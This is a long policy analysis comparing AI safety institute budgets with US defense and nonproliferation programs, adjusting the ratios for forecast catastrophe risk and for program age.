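A common mistake is to compare several years of AI safety money with one year of defense money. Civil Service World reported that "£240m will go to the AI Security Institute". That sum is about $322 million and covers four years. DARPA's 2026 budget is 54 times the yearly average, but dividing it by the full sum gives 13, or 1.1 orders of magnitude. Adding the October money to make £360 million would lower the ratio to 9, but most of the drop from 54 would come from counting four years as one.

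A sum quoted without the words "a year" may not be an annual budget. A quick check is to divide it by the institute's staff. At £240 million a year, AISI would have about £2.4 million for each of its roughly 100 technical staff, against £600,000 at £60 million a year. Multiplying DARPA's annual budget by four, instead of dividing AISI's total by four, also gives the right ratio, since $17.3 billion is about 54 times $322 million.

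The other mistake is to divide a request by an appropriation, or the reverse. DARPA gives its $5.039 billion request for 2027 and its $4.322 billion enacted budget for 2026 in consecutive sentences, with the request first. Dividing the request by CAISSI's $10 million appropriation gives 504. Dividing DARPA's enacted budget by the $27 million that the president requested for CAISSI gives 160. The first ratio is about three times the second, so a writer could make the gap look larger or smaller by choosing between them.

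Readers can spot this mistake by checking the fiscal years. Any ratio that used a 2027 DARPA budget in the summer of 2026 relied on a request, because Congress hadn't yet appropriated the money. If the ratio compared that request with CAISI's $10 million, it mixed figures from different years and different stages of the budget process.

The president's budget request can be a poor guide to what Congress enacts. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave NIST's main research account $492 million more than the president had requested, according to Federal Budget IQ. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) puts the account's total at $1,249.2 million, of which $843.9 million was for the laboratory programs. A ratio that used the whole account as NIST's laboratory budget would overstate that budget by almost half, even though both figures are enacted and from the same year.

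## Weighing the gap against the size of the threats

The United States provides 237 times as much money for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation (DNN) as for CAISSI, its AI safety institute. Whether that gap is out of proportion depends on how much harm each of them exists to prevent. The usual measure is expected harm, the chance that an event happens in a given year multiplied by the number of people it would kill:

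H = p × N

An event with a 1% yearly chance of killing 100,000 people has an expected harm of 1,000 deaths a year. This is an average over a very long period, since the event kills nobody in most years. Spending per expected death is the yearly budget divided by expected harm, so a program against this event with a yearly budget of $50 million would spend $50,000 per expected death. The cost per life saved depends on how many of those deaths the program prevents, which could be nearly all or none.

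### Deriving the risk-adjusted ratio

D and A are again a defense budget and an AI safety budget. H_D is the expected harm of the threat that the defense program addresses, and H_AI is the expected harm from AI. Dividing one program's spending per expected death by the other's gives the risk-adjusted ratio:

(D ÷ H_D) ÷ (A ÷ H_AI) = (D ÷ A) × (H_AI ÷ H_D)

It is the spending ratio multiplied by AI's expected harm and divided by the other threat's expected harm. A result of 1 means both programs have the same funding per expected death, and a result above 1 means the defense program has more.

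Setting the result to 1 gives the break-even point, H_D ÷ H_AI = D ÷ A. DNN's budget is roughly 240 times CAISSI's, so the two spend equally per unit of expected harm only if DNN's threat has 240 times the expected harm of AI. If AI's expected harm is ten times that of DNN's threat, DNN has 2,400 times as much funding per unit of expected harm. If AI's expected harm is a thousand times smaller, the ratio falls to 0.24, and AI has more funding relative to its expected harm.

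The break-even point is easier to use than the ratio itself, because a reader only has to judge whether the true value is above or below it.

### Which threat belongs to which program

Dividing DNN's budget by the expected deaths from all nuclear war would make the program look badly underfunded. DNN works against nuclear theft and proliferation, but much of the risk of nuclear war comes from existing arsenals, and DNN can do little about a war between the United States and Russia.

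Even the narrower match is hard to make, because experts disagree about which half of DNN's job matters more. *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat* (Jenkins and Lauder, 2016) presents two views. In one, nuclear terrorism is a smaller danger within the larger one of states getting nuclear weapons, and measures against proliferation would largely address it too. John Lauder, former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, holds the other view, that the terrorist threat is growing and needs its own precautions.

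Forecasts of proliferation have a poor record. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Alarmism* cites a 1958 prediction of a rapid rise in the number of nuclear powers by the mid-1960s, and few of the countries capable of building a bomb have done so. But the political scientist Graham Allison argues in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (2009) that such warnings pushed governments into creating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that the treaty is why 184 countries, 40 of them technically capable, have renounced the bomb. Both accounts fit the history, so it can't settle how much harm programs like DNN prevent.

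The same problem affects any estimate made while a program is running. The risk of nuclear theft may be low partly because of the money spent to prevent it. If a program halves the danger on a constant budget, its spending per expected death doubles, even though the program has worked well.

The other defense lines are harder to match to a single threat, because the budgets of Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) and DTRA each cover several. Some of CTR's money goes toward reducing the threat of nuclear theft, as DNN's does, so counting only DNN's budget slightly understates spending against that threat. Adding all of CTR would raise the ratio from 237 to 265.

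DARPA's budget can't be divided by the size of a threat, because the agency's mission isn't tied to any one danger. Its budget could be compared with the risk of a great-power war, but the ships, aircraft and troops in the rest of the trillion-dollar defense budget also address that risk, and any estimate of DARPA's share would be a guess. The 432-to-1 ratio between DARPA's and CAISI's budgets therefore can't be adjusted for risk.

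### Estimates of catastrophe from AI

Most estimates of AI risk cover several decades, while budgets cover a year. If P is the probability over n years, the constant yearly probability is:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

A 10% chance over the 75 years to 2100 is about 0.14% a year. Dividing 10% by 75 gives 0.13%, which is close enough for small risks, but the same shortcut fails for large ones. A 20% yearly risk comes to 89% over ten years, not the 200% that multiplying would give.

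The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). They had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1% (*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*). For extinction by AI alone, Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* gives 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters.

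Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that the organizers hoped months of argument would bring the two groups closer to agreement, but on most risks it didn't. Later events give a small reason to favor the experts on AI. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but according to Longterm Wiki, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to AI advances that then happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. However, predicting how fast AI will improve is a different skill from predicting whether it will kill people, and the tournament ended before ChatGPT came out.

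In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed a much larger and more technical population, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It randomly assigned them different wordings of the question about extinction or similarly severe outcomes. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording (AI Impacts' *FAQ*). One wording covers the next hundred years, and 5% over that period is about 0.05% a year. The similar answers across wordings make the survey more credible, but they don't show that AI researchers are good at forecasting disasters.

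The most useful estimates for a 2026 budget come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow and AI is only a capable assistant. That median rises to 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

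Here are those estimates on one scale, counting "catastrophe" as 800 million deaths, about a tenth of the world's population, and "extinction" as 8 billion.

| Estimate | Event | Chance by 2100 | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts 2026, slow AI progress | Catastrophe | 2% | 0.027% | 216,000 |
| Experts 2026, rapid AI progress | Catastrophe | 10% | 0.14% | 1,120,000 |
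| Superforecasters 2022 | Extinction | 0.38% | 0.005% | 390,000 |
| Experts 2022 | Extinction | 3% | 0.039% | 3,100,000 |

The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction implies almost twice as many expected deaths as the 2% chance of catastrophe in the top row, because extinction kills ten times as many people as the smallest event that counts as a catastrophe. The top two rows are minimums because a catastrophe could kill more people than this minimum. The calculations below use 216,000 as the low estimate and 1,120,000 as the high one.

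The yearly figures also assume that the risk stays constant, which the 2026 experts don't believe. With rapid progress, their answers imply a risk of about 0.22% a year until 2030 and 0.11% a year after 2050. With slow progress, the risk is lowest at the start, at about 0.018% a year. Comparing the 2026 budget with the risk in the years up to 2030 would raise the high estimate to about 1.8 million deaths a year and lower the low one to about 140,000.

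Individual forecasters vary even more than these groups. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting team, published members' probabilities for an AI disaster that ranged from 1% to 40%. One member reached 40% by estimating a 40% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years, a 70% chance of a million AI-related deaths if it arrives, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Those deaths include ones in AI-powered wars. Another member said their estimate swung between 0.2% and 20%, and suggested averaging several attempts.

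Counting wars makes it hard to distinguish AI's expected harm from the harm that defense programs try to prevent. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) considers how AI could contribute to nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage and the failure of governments and infrastructure, as well as how it could leave people without control over their own future. An AI-assisted nuclear theft would then count toward both AI's expected harm and the expected harm from the threats DNN works to reduce. If half of AI's expected deaths came through dangers that defense programs already cover, removing those deaths from the AI side would halve the risk-adjusted ratio.

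### Bunn, Mueller and the terrorist bomb

Nuclear terrorism has a longer history of quantified argument than AI risk, though not a calmer one. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, broke the danger into steps that experts could argue about separately. His example starts with two terrorist groups capable of an attempt, each with a 30% yearly chance of making one, which gives 0.6 attempts a year. A group can try to get a weapon or material in four ways:

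| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft by insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Gift or sale by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| **Total** | | | **20%** |

Bunn then gives the group a 40% chance of turning what it gets into a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. Multiplying these by the 20% gives a 5.6% chance of success per attempt. With 0.6 attempts a year, the yearly risk is about 3.4%, or 29% over a decade. He calls this one plausible set of values and notes that readers can enter their own.

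The political scientist John Mueller reached a very different answer in *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters* (Issues in Science and Technology). He listed 20 barriers that terrorists would have to clear in sequence. Among other things, they would have to corrupt insiders without being betrayed, smuggle the material past border guards and criminals, recruit skilled people who could leave their jobs unnoticed, run a machine shop in secret for months, and move a bomb weighing a ton or more into the target country. If they had a 50% chance of clearing each barrier, which Mueller considers generous, their chance of success would be less than one in a million per attempt. If they had a one-in-three chance at each, it would be less than one in three billion.

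Bunn's chance of success per attempt is almost 60,000 times Mueller's more generous figure. Most of the difference comes from how the two men divide up the same operation. Twenty independent barriers would give Bunn's 5.6% if the chance of clearing each one were 87%. A group good enough to clear the early barriers is probably better than average at the later ones too, so treating the barriers as 20 independent coin flips is likely to make the estimated chance of success too low.

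Allison objects to the list itself. He says some of the steps would come before any attempt to get material, so they shouldn't count against a group that has already started, and others are unnecessary, such as having a technical team waiting in the target country. Mueller also assumes that guards would notice a theft and give chase, but in 18 documented seizures of stolen bomb material, nobody had reported it missing. Removing eight barriers and keeping the 50% chance at the rest would raise the odds to about one in 4,000, still far below Bunn's figure.

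Allison also relied on estimates much higher than Bunn's. The physicist Richard Garwin told Congress in 2007 that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city was 20% a year. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, objected that this rate made an attack almost certain within 20 years and suggested about a tenth of it, which is close to Bunn's estimate. NDU Press (2018) makes the similar point that a 10% yearly chance becomes 99.5% over 50 years.

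No terrorist has set off a nuclear bomb since then. If Garwin's 20% a year had been right, the chance of 19 years without an attack would be about 1.4%, so his estimate was almost certainly too high. At Bunn's 3.4% a year, the chance of 20 years without an attack is about 50%. The absence of attacks is therefore weak evidence for Mueller's estimate over Bunn's, and no evidence against an intermediate figure such as 1% a decade.

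The ten-year risk of nuclear terrorism has probably fallen below Bunn's estimate of 29%. In his model, the risk drops to 14% if security upgrades halve the success rate of thefts, cut black-market purchases by 40% and deter a fifth of the attempts. Bunn and Roth (2017) say that governments have greatly improved the protection of nuclear material since the early 1990s, and they describe a terrorist bomb as a low-probability event. They estimate that a 10-kiloton bomb in Midtown Manhattan on a working day might kill half a million people, not counting deaths from fallout. Most cities are less crowded, so assuming 500,000 deaths for every attack probably overstates the harm.

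Combining the 2006 probability with that death toll gives 17,000 expected deaths a year. Both inputs favor the nuclear side, so this is a lenient test of DNN's funding. A probability of 1% a decade gives about 500 deaths a year, and combining Mueller's one in a million with Bunn's 0.6 attempts gives less than one death a year.

### Where the conclusion changes

Nuclear terrorism is only part of DNN's task, so the expected harm it addresses has to include some of the risk from new nuclear states. No good estimate of that share exists, but the 2026 survey provides an upper limit. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. The remaining 5 percentage points cover nuclear war, pandemics and everything else, and equal about 544,000 expected deaths a year.

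The table divides DNN's $2,367 million budget by four versions of the harm it might prevent. The third row assumes, purely for illustration, that new nuclear states account for a tenth of the non-AI risk. The last two columns show the risk-adjusted ratios of DNN to CAISSI.

| What DNN is assumed to address | Expected deaths per year | DNN's dollars per expected death | Ratio, low AI risk | Ratio, high AI risk |
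|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist bomb, 1% a decade | 500 | $4.7 million | 102,000 | 531,000 |
| Terrorist bomb, Bunn's 2006 example | 17,000 | $139,000 | 3,000 | 15,600 |
| Bunn's example plus new nuclear states | 70,000 | $34,000 | 730 | 3,800 |
| Every catastrophe not caused by AI | 544,000 | $4,400 | 94 | 490 |

CAISSI's $10 million is $46 per expected death on the low AI estimate and $9 on the high one. DNN has far more money per expected death in all eight cases, and in seven of them the risk-adjusted gap is wider than the unadjusted ratio of 237. The exception is the bottom row with the low AI estimate, which divides DNN's budget by expected deaths from both pandemics and nuclear war but leaves out the other budgets that address those threats.

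A skeptic about AI catastrophe gets the opposite result. In the 2026 survey, the median expert also gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, which is about 3.9% a year. Someone who accepts this forecast but thinks AI will never kill people on a mass scale might put the typical event at 50 deaths, making AI's expected harm about two deaths a year. CAISSI's budget is then $5 million per expected death, 36 times DNN's on Bunn's example, so the AI institute looks generously funded. The typical event would have to kill about 1,800 people for the two programs to have equal funding per expected death.

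The answer depends almost entirely on whether a reader accepts a real chance of mass death from AI, and that chance doesn't have to be large. This table shows the break-even probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, at which DNN and the AI safety budget have equal money per expected death. At higher probabilities, DNN has more money per expected death.

| What DNN is assumed to address | CAISSI (spending ratio 237) | AISI (30) | International broad count, 2027–28 (6.5) |
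|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist bomb, Bunn's 2006 example | 0.0007% | 0.005% | 0.02% |
| Bunn's example plus new nuclear states | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Every catastrophe not caused by AI | 0.02% | 0.17% | 0.8% |

The low estimate of 2% is higher than the break-even point in every cell of the table, ranging from almost 3,000 times the one in the top left corner to only two and a half times the one in the bottom right. Someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 0.05% would conclude that CAISSI has less money per expected death than DNN on every row, but that the broad international total has more than DNN on the lower two rows.

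Counting only deaths leaves out other harm, and this probably understates the nuclear threat more than the AI threat. In Bunn's example, one attack costs $4 trillion, including some of the resulting economic and political damage, so the expected loss is more than $100 billion a year. Even if the chance of an attack is only 1% a decade, the expected loss is $4 billion a year, well above DNN's current budget. Bunn and Roth cite an estimate that an attack would push 30 million people in poorer countries into extreme poverty. An AI catastrophe that killed 800 million people would also cause economic damage, but it already counts for 1,600 times as much as a bomb in Manhattan when only deaths are counted.

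### Whether the numbers can bear division

Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, give the most thorough argument against calculations of this kind. They discuss nuclear terrorism, but the argument applies to AI as well. An insurer can estimate how often young men crash their cars because many have already done so. There is no comparable record of nuclear terrorism, so an analyst has to compare it with similar events and state a degree of belief. When there are no similar events either, they say, experts know too little to estimate the probability, and a number only makes a guess look scientific. They call such dangers "virtual risks" and compare them to an invasion by hostile aliens.

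They apply this to Bunn's black-market figures, which rest on two groups, al Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, neither of which bought a bomb or the material for one. They also say expert estimates range from one in three billion a year to more than one in two. That comparison is a little unfair, because Mueller's one in three billion is a chance per attempt and Allison's "more than 50 percent" covers a decade. Putting both on a yearly basis narrows the range only slightly, leaving a difference of more than eight orders of magnitude.

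AI catastrophe looks like a virtual risk by the same test. It has never happened, and the survey medians summarize beliefs rather than frequencies. The people who answer such surveys also tend to take the subject seriously. Dividing one such number by another compounds the uncertainty, so a risk-adjusted ratio of 15,600 can't be trusted even to the nearest power of ten.

Defenders of the models mostly accept this but dispute what follows from it. In *More Nuclear Terrorism*, the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis says that probabilistic models are useful only for deciding how to divide resources among ways of preventing and responding to attacks. He quotes Bunn as saying that a systematic approach shows where people disagree and which information would narrow the range. Downes and Hobbs also recommend using models to locate disagreements, so the two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests.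 They still disagree about whether the final number means anything.

Congress gave one program $2,367 million and the other at most $10 million, which implies a view of how the two threats compare even if nobody calculated it or wrote it down. Some current and former officials can express their views about AI without giving a probability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey in which a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. The experts' answer isn't a probability, but it is hard to reconcile with a belief that the chance is one in a hundred thousand.

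The more practical reply is to rely only on results that hold up when the inputs change. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL, 2024) quotes an analysis in which the high end of one plausible range would justify five times as much defensive spending as the low end. It recommends looking for general insights that aren't sensitive to particular values. By that standard, none of the ratios in the first table of the previous subsection is worth quoting as a finding. The direction of the CAISSI comparison holds up as long as the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is above 0.02%.

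Mueller would add that it makes sense to ignore even a catastrophe if its probability is low enough. He notes that Britain could kill millions of Americans with its submarine missiles at any time, yet nobody worries about it. Mueller and Stewart (2010) argue in *Hardly Existential* that the risk from terrorism in general is already within the range regulators usually treat as acceptable. With a cutoff of one in a million a year, a rule like this would remove AI from the comparison if the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were below about 0.0075%. For that to be the case, the 2026 experts' lower median of 2% would have to be more than 250 times too high.

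## Comparing the programs in their first years

AISI and CAISI are about three years old, while DARPA dates from 1958 and CTR from 1991. A reasonable objection is that any new office looks tiny beside an established agency, so the institutes should be compared with defense programs at the same age. If age explains the gap, DARPA and CTR should have had much smaller budgets in their first years than they have now.

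### ARPA after Sputnik

Neil McElroy became US defense secretary in October 1957, five days after the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. On 7 February 1958 he set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which took its present name, DARPA, in 1972. DARPA's *ARPA Is Born* lists the agency's first research areas as space technology, ballistic missile defense and solid propellants.

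ARPA's leaders had to present a budget for fiscal 1959 within about a month of starting work. They requested about $500 million, a round start-up figure with little analysis behind it, and Congress provided all of it. The table shows ARPA's funding in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The US fiscal year then ran from July to June.

| Fiscal year | Provided | Committed | Provided, excluding space work |
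|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 (from February) | 83 | 43 | Unknown |
| 1959 | 520 | 466 | 158 |
| 1960 | 455 | 276 | 148 |
| 1961 | 215 | 207 | 148 |
| 1962 | 186 | 219 | 186 |

"Committed" is the closest available figure to obligations. It is the money ARPA assigned to the Army, Navy and Air Force offices that signed its contracts, so money was committed slightly before it was legally obligated. In 1962 commitments were higher than the appropriation because ARPA could still use money from earlier years.

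ARPA committed only about half of its 1958 money, mostly because it had less than five months to do so. In 1960 it committed only 61%, partly because projects had left the agency and partly because it relied for contracting on the military services' procurement offices, which tended to do their own service's work first. When a new director took over around the start of 1960, he found a six-month backlog.

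ARPA's budget fell after 1959 mostly because it lost its space projects, not because of its performance. Congress hadn't decided who should control space, so it authorized ARPA for only one year to run space projects chosen by the president. The scientific satellites moved to NASA in October 1958. The military satellites stayed longer, and the 1960 budget still had $307 million for space. McElroy decided in September 1959 to give most of that work to the military services. Van Atta (2008) says in *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery* that the space work left within the first year to become NASA, which is accurate only for the scientific satellites.

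Congress gave ARPA everything the president requested for it from 1959 to 1962, so the cuts came from inside the executive branch. ARPA wanted $738 million for 1960 and got $455 million after White House review. Its first director thought the work needed about $1 billion in 1961. After ARPA lost its space projects, its appropriation stayed between $186 million and $278 million a year until 1975, while inflation reduced what it could buy.

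### Nunn-Lugar and the money that lapsed

A failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 and the breakup of the Soviet Union raised fears about the security of Soviet nuclear weapons. Congress responded that November by establishing CTR, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*. The founding law is known as Nunn-Lugar after its main sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. It passed the Senate 86 to 8, according to the Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act*, which is critical of the program.

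The law let the Pentagon transfer up to $400 million from its existing budget but added no new money. *Soviet Nuclear Weapons* (1993), by GAO, the audit office of Congress, reports that the fiscal 1993 defense appropriations act made another $400 million available for transfer. Congress began appropriating money directly to Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) in fiscal 1994.

| Fiscal year | Provided | Obligated since the program began |
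|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Up to $400 million, by transfer | Unknown |
| 1993 | Up to $400 million, by transfer | Unknown |
| 1994 | $400 million, appropriated | $223 million by June 1994 |
| 1995 | $400 million, planned | Almost $600 million expected by the end of the year |
| 1996 | About $300–400 million | Unknown |

GAO's *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (July 1992) found that CTR had enough money but had not yet tied most of its first $400 million to specific projects. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1994) found that CTR had still obligated only 23% of the $969 million planned for 36 projects and had paid out only about $50 million.

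Much of the delay came from the countries receiving the help. Ukraine took nearly a year to sign an agreement on dismantling missiles and bombers, which held up $135 million. The Russian parliament delayed a center for former weapons scientists by almost two years. American railcars were hard to adapt for carrying warheads on Russian railways, so the United States spent two years developing equipment to improve Russian railcars.

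The method of funding caused the rest. Before CTR could use its transfer authority, it had to find money it could take from another defense account. Officials missed the two-year deadline for using $212 million of the 1992 authority, so that amount lapsed, leaving $188 million. They also had trouble finding sources for $310 million of 1993 projects. Subtracting that from the year's $400 million leaves $90 million. The two remainders add up to $278 million, the amount GAO says the program had available in March 1994. Congress had nominally provided $800 million by then.

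Officials requested CTR's later budgets without having estimated what the job would cost. They told GAO that they would keep asking for $400 million a year because they believed Congress had accepted that amount. The Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2003) reports that Congress continued to provide around $300–400 million a year. Most members supported the program's core aims, but some doubted that every project helped US security or that Russia was fully committed.

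Threat reduction grew mostly outside the original program, Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR). By 2012 the Defense, Energy and State departments were together spending more than $1 billion a year on threat reduction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2012). CTR's $283 million for 2026 is less than a third of its first-year authority, adjusted for inflation.

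### DTRA's ready-made start

DTRA was large from the start because the agencies that merged to form it in 1998 already had staff, laboratories, contracts and budgets. CTR alone, part of which moved into DTRA, was receiving $300–400 million a year, or roughly $600–800 million in 2026 prices.

The comparison below excludes DTRA because its first-year budget would reflect the size of its predecessors rather than how quickly Congress funds a new task.

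### The same age, side by side

The next table gives each program's funding by year of its life, in millions of dollars. The ARPA and CTR figures are in 2026 prices, assuming that consumer prices have risen roughly 11-fold since ARPA's first years and 2.3-fold since CTR's. The AISI figures use the earlier rate of $1.34 to the pound and split its first £100 million evenly over two years. The institutes' figures are not adjusted for inflation. Adjusting them would raise the oldest by about a tenth at most.

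| Year of program | ARPA (from fiscal 1958) | ARPA without space work | CTR (from fiscal 1992) | AISI (from 2023–24) | CAISSI (from fiscal 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 910 | Unknown | 920 | 67 | Up to 10 |
| 2 | 5,720 | 1,740 | 920 | 67 | About 10 |
| 3 | 5,010 | 1,630 | 920 | 92 | Up to 10 |
| 4 | 2,370 | 1,630 | 920 (planned) | 80 | 27 (request) |
| 5 | 2,050 | 2,050 | 690–920 | 80, or 134 with the October 2026 money | Unknown |

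Adjusted for inflation, ARPA's second-year budget was larger than DARPA's 2026 budget of $4,322 million. A price index for the whole economy, which has risen somewhat less than ninefold since 1959, would lower the ARPA figures by about a fifth and make the two budgets roughly equal. By either measure, ARPA was already about as large in its second year as it is now, or larger.

The table of ratios below includes a lenient count, meant to favor the age objection as much as possible. For ARPA, it uses only the second and third years and excludes space, since satellites and rockets cost far more than software testing. For CTR, it divides what the program had obligated by June 1994, about $513 million in 2026 prices, by all the funding the institutes were due to receive over three years.

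| Ratio | 2026 budgets | First three years, money provided | First years, lenient count |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA to CAISSI | 432 | 388 | 168 |
| DARPA to AISI | 54 | 51 | 21 |
| CTR to CAISSI | 28 | 92 | 17 |
| CTR to AISI | 3.5 | 12 | 2.3 |

By money provided, the institutes' young age explains almost none of their gap with DARPA. Comparing them with CTR in its first years makes the gap with CTR more than three times as wide.

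The lenient count narrows the gap between DARPA and CAISSI from 2.6 orders of magnitude to about 2.2, and the gap between CTR and CAISSI from 1.5 to about 1.3. With the whole-economy price index, the DARPA ratio would still be about 130.

Comparing programs at the same age makes more difference for AISI, partly because the gaps between its budget and theirs are smaller. ARPA's fifth-year budget was 15 times the $134 million that AISI would have in 2027–28 if the October money is spread over three years. DARPA's 2026 budget is 32 times that amount, so the same-age comparison roughly halves the ratio. CTR had paid out only about $115 million in 2026 prices by June 1994, around half of what AISI was due to receive in its first three years. AISI's actual payments are unknown, but it may well have spent more in those three years than CTR had by June 1994.

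Age explains little or none of the American institute's budget gap with DARPA, and at most about a factor of three. For AISI, it could explain about half of the ratio, depending on the year.

### What the defense programs inherited

The analogy is weaker than it appears in the tables, because the defense programs didn't start from nothing. ARPA took over an Air Force reconnaissance satellite program that already had major contractors, along with the Navy's and Army's scientific satellites. By June 1959 it had about 70 professional staff at its headquarters, fewer than the 100 technical staff that AISI has reported. It could manage hundreds of millions of dollars because the military services handled its contracts and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit, supplied many of its scientists.

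CTR also depended on its parent department for money. About $800 million of its first $1.2 billion was supposed to come from other defense activities, and the Pentagon could afford to offer it. Finding $400 million elsewhere in the defense budget was difficult, but NIST, CAISI's parent, could not find that much without closing laboratories, because its whole laboratory budget is $843.9 million.

Some of the early defense money therefore paid for work that the government was already doing. Counting only new money would shrink the early defense budgets, so program age would explain more of the gap between them and AI safety budgets. ARPA's totals don't separate new money from transferred money. If half of its 1959 budget had moved from the military services, for example, the new money would be about $2.9 billion in 2026 prices, or 286 times CAISSI's second-year budget instead of 572 times.

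The AI institutes also inherited some resources. CAISI can draw on NIST's measurement expertise and on colleagues doing other AI work, and AISI grew out of a taskforce that already had £100 million. But neither took over a large set of running contracts, so they had to spend more of their early money building an organization.

The choice of programs also favors the defense side. ARPA, CTR and DTRA all survived, though some of ARPA's own officers thought in 1959 that it should close once it lost its space programs. Including defense programs that started small and ended after a few years would probably lower the typical early budget. Three cases, each following a crisis or a reorganization, are too few to show what governments usually spend on a new danger.

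## What the money buys, and whether the gap shows underspending

In fiscal 2026, CAISI could spend up to $10 million and Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) $283 million. Those figures don't show what the money bought. The gap amounts to underspending only if the next million dollars would prevent more harm at an AI safety institute than at a threat-reduction program. That depends on what each buys, what each has achieved so far, and whether the institutes could use more money.

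### Plants, contractors and testers

At first, in 1992, the Pentagon's CTR program mostly sent the former Soviet states equipment such as cranes, cutting tools and vehicles, according to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005). Later it hired American contractors to help take missiles apart, and from 2001 five large firms and their subcontractors carried out most of the projects. The money has also paid for storage buildings, chemical weapons destruction and secure shipments of warheads.

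CTR now spends more on training and equipping partner countries. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency reports that in fiscal 2025 the program finished renovating a high-security laboratory in Thailand and trained 32 Moldovan border police to detect radiation. It also disposed of a million pounds of a missile fuel ingredient that a partner country had seized.

Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation (DNN) pays for work that includes removing weapons-usable uranium from other countries, building satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions, and reviewing roughly 10,000 export license applications. The fiscal 2026 request in the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* would also fund experts to evaluate advanced AI models for knowledge of nuclear and radiological weapons. That work belongs in the broad count of AI safety spending, but the request does not list a separate amount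 for it.

AI safety institutes spend most of their money on staff, computing and outside research. Pay and benefits make up about a third of the increase NIST requested for CAISI in 2027, at about $200,000 per post for a full year.

### Cost per member of staff

CAISSI doesn't publish its headcount, but Transformer reported in July 2026 that AISI had more than three times as many staff and almost six times as much funding. If the staff ratio also holds for technical roles, CAISSI has about 30 technical staff. Transformer counted CAISSI's funding as $15 million, made up of the $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

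The table shows each body's money per staff member. The headcounts for DTRA and DARPA are approximate, and DTRA's is an assumption.

| Body and year | Money | Staff | Money per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, fiscal 2026, with the loan | $15 million | About 30 technical (inferred) | $0.5 million |
| All AI work at NIST, fiscal 2026 | $56 million | 93 posts | $0.6 million |
| AISI, 2026–27 | £60 million ($80 million) | About 100 technical | $0.8 million |
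| DTRA with CTR, fiscal 2026 | $1,618 million | About 2,000 (assumed) | $0.8 million |
| DARPA, fiscal 2026 | $4,322 million | About 220 | $20 million |
| ARPA, fiscal 1959, in 2026 prices | $5,720 million | About 70 professional | $82 million |

The AISI and CAISSI rows leave out support staff, so their true cost per employee is lower than shown. Even so, AISI and DTRA probably have fairly similar costs per employee, and their budgets differ mostly because the agencies differ in size.

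DARPA's budget is 54 times AISI's, but it has only about 2.2 times as many staff, so it has about 25 times as much money per employee. Because outside teams do DARPA's research, budget per employee mostly reflects how much work an agency contracts out, and is a poor guide to efficiency.

### Warheads, missiles and an unused plant

CTR recorded what it eliminated. The table is based on the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) and the fuller version in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022).

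| Item | Amount around 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Mobile missile launchers | 442 | 197 | 359 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Declared chemical agent, metric tons | – | 4,128 | 5,477 |

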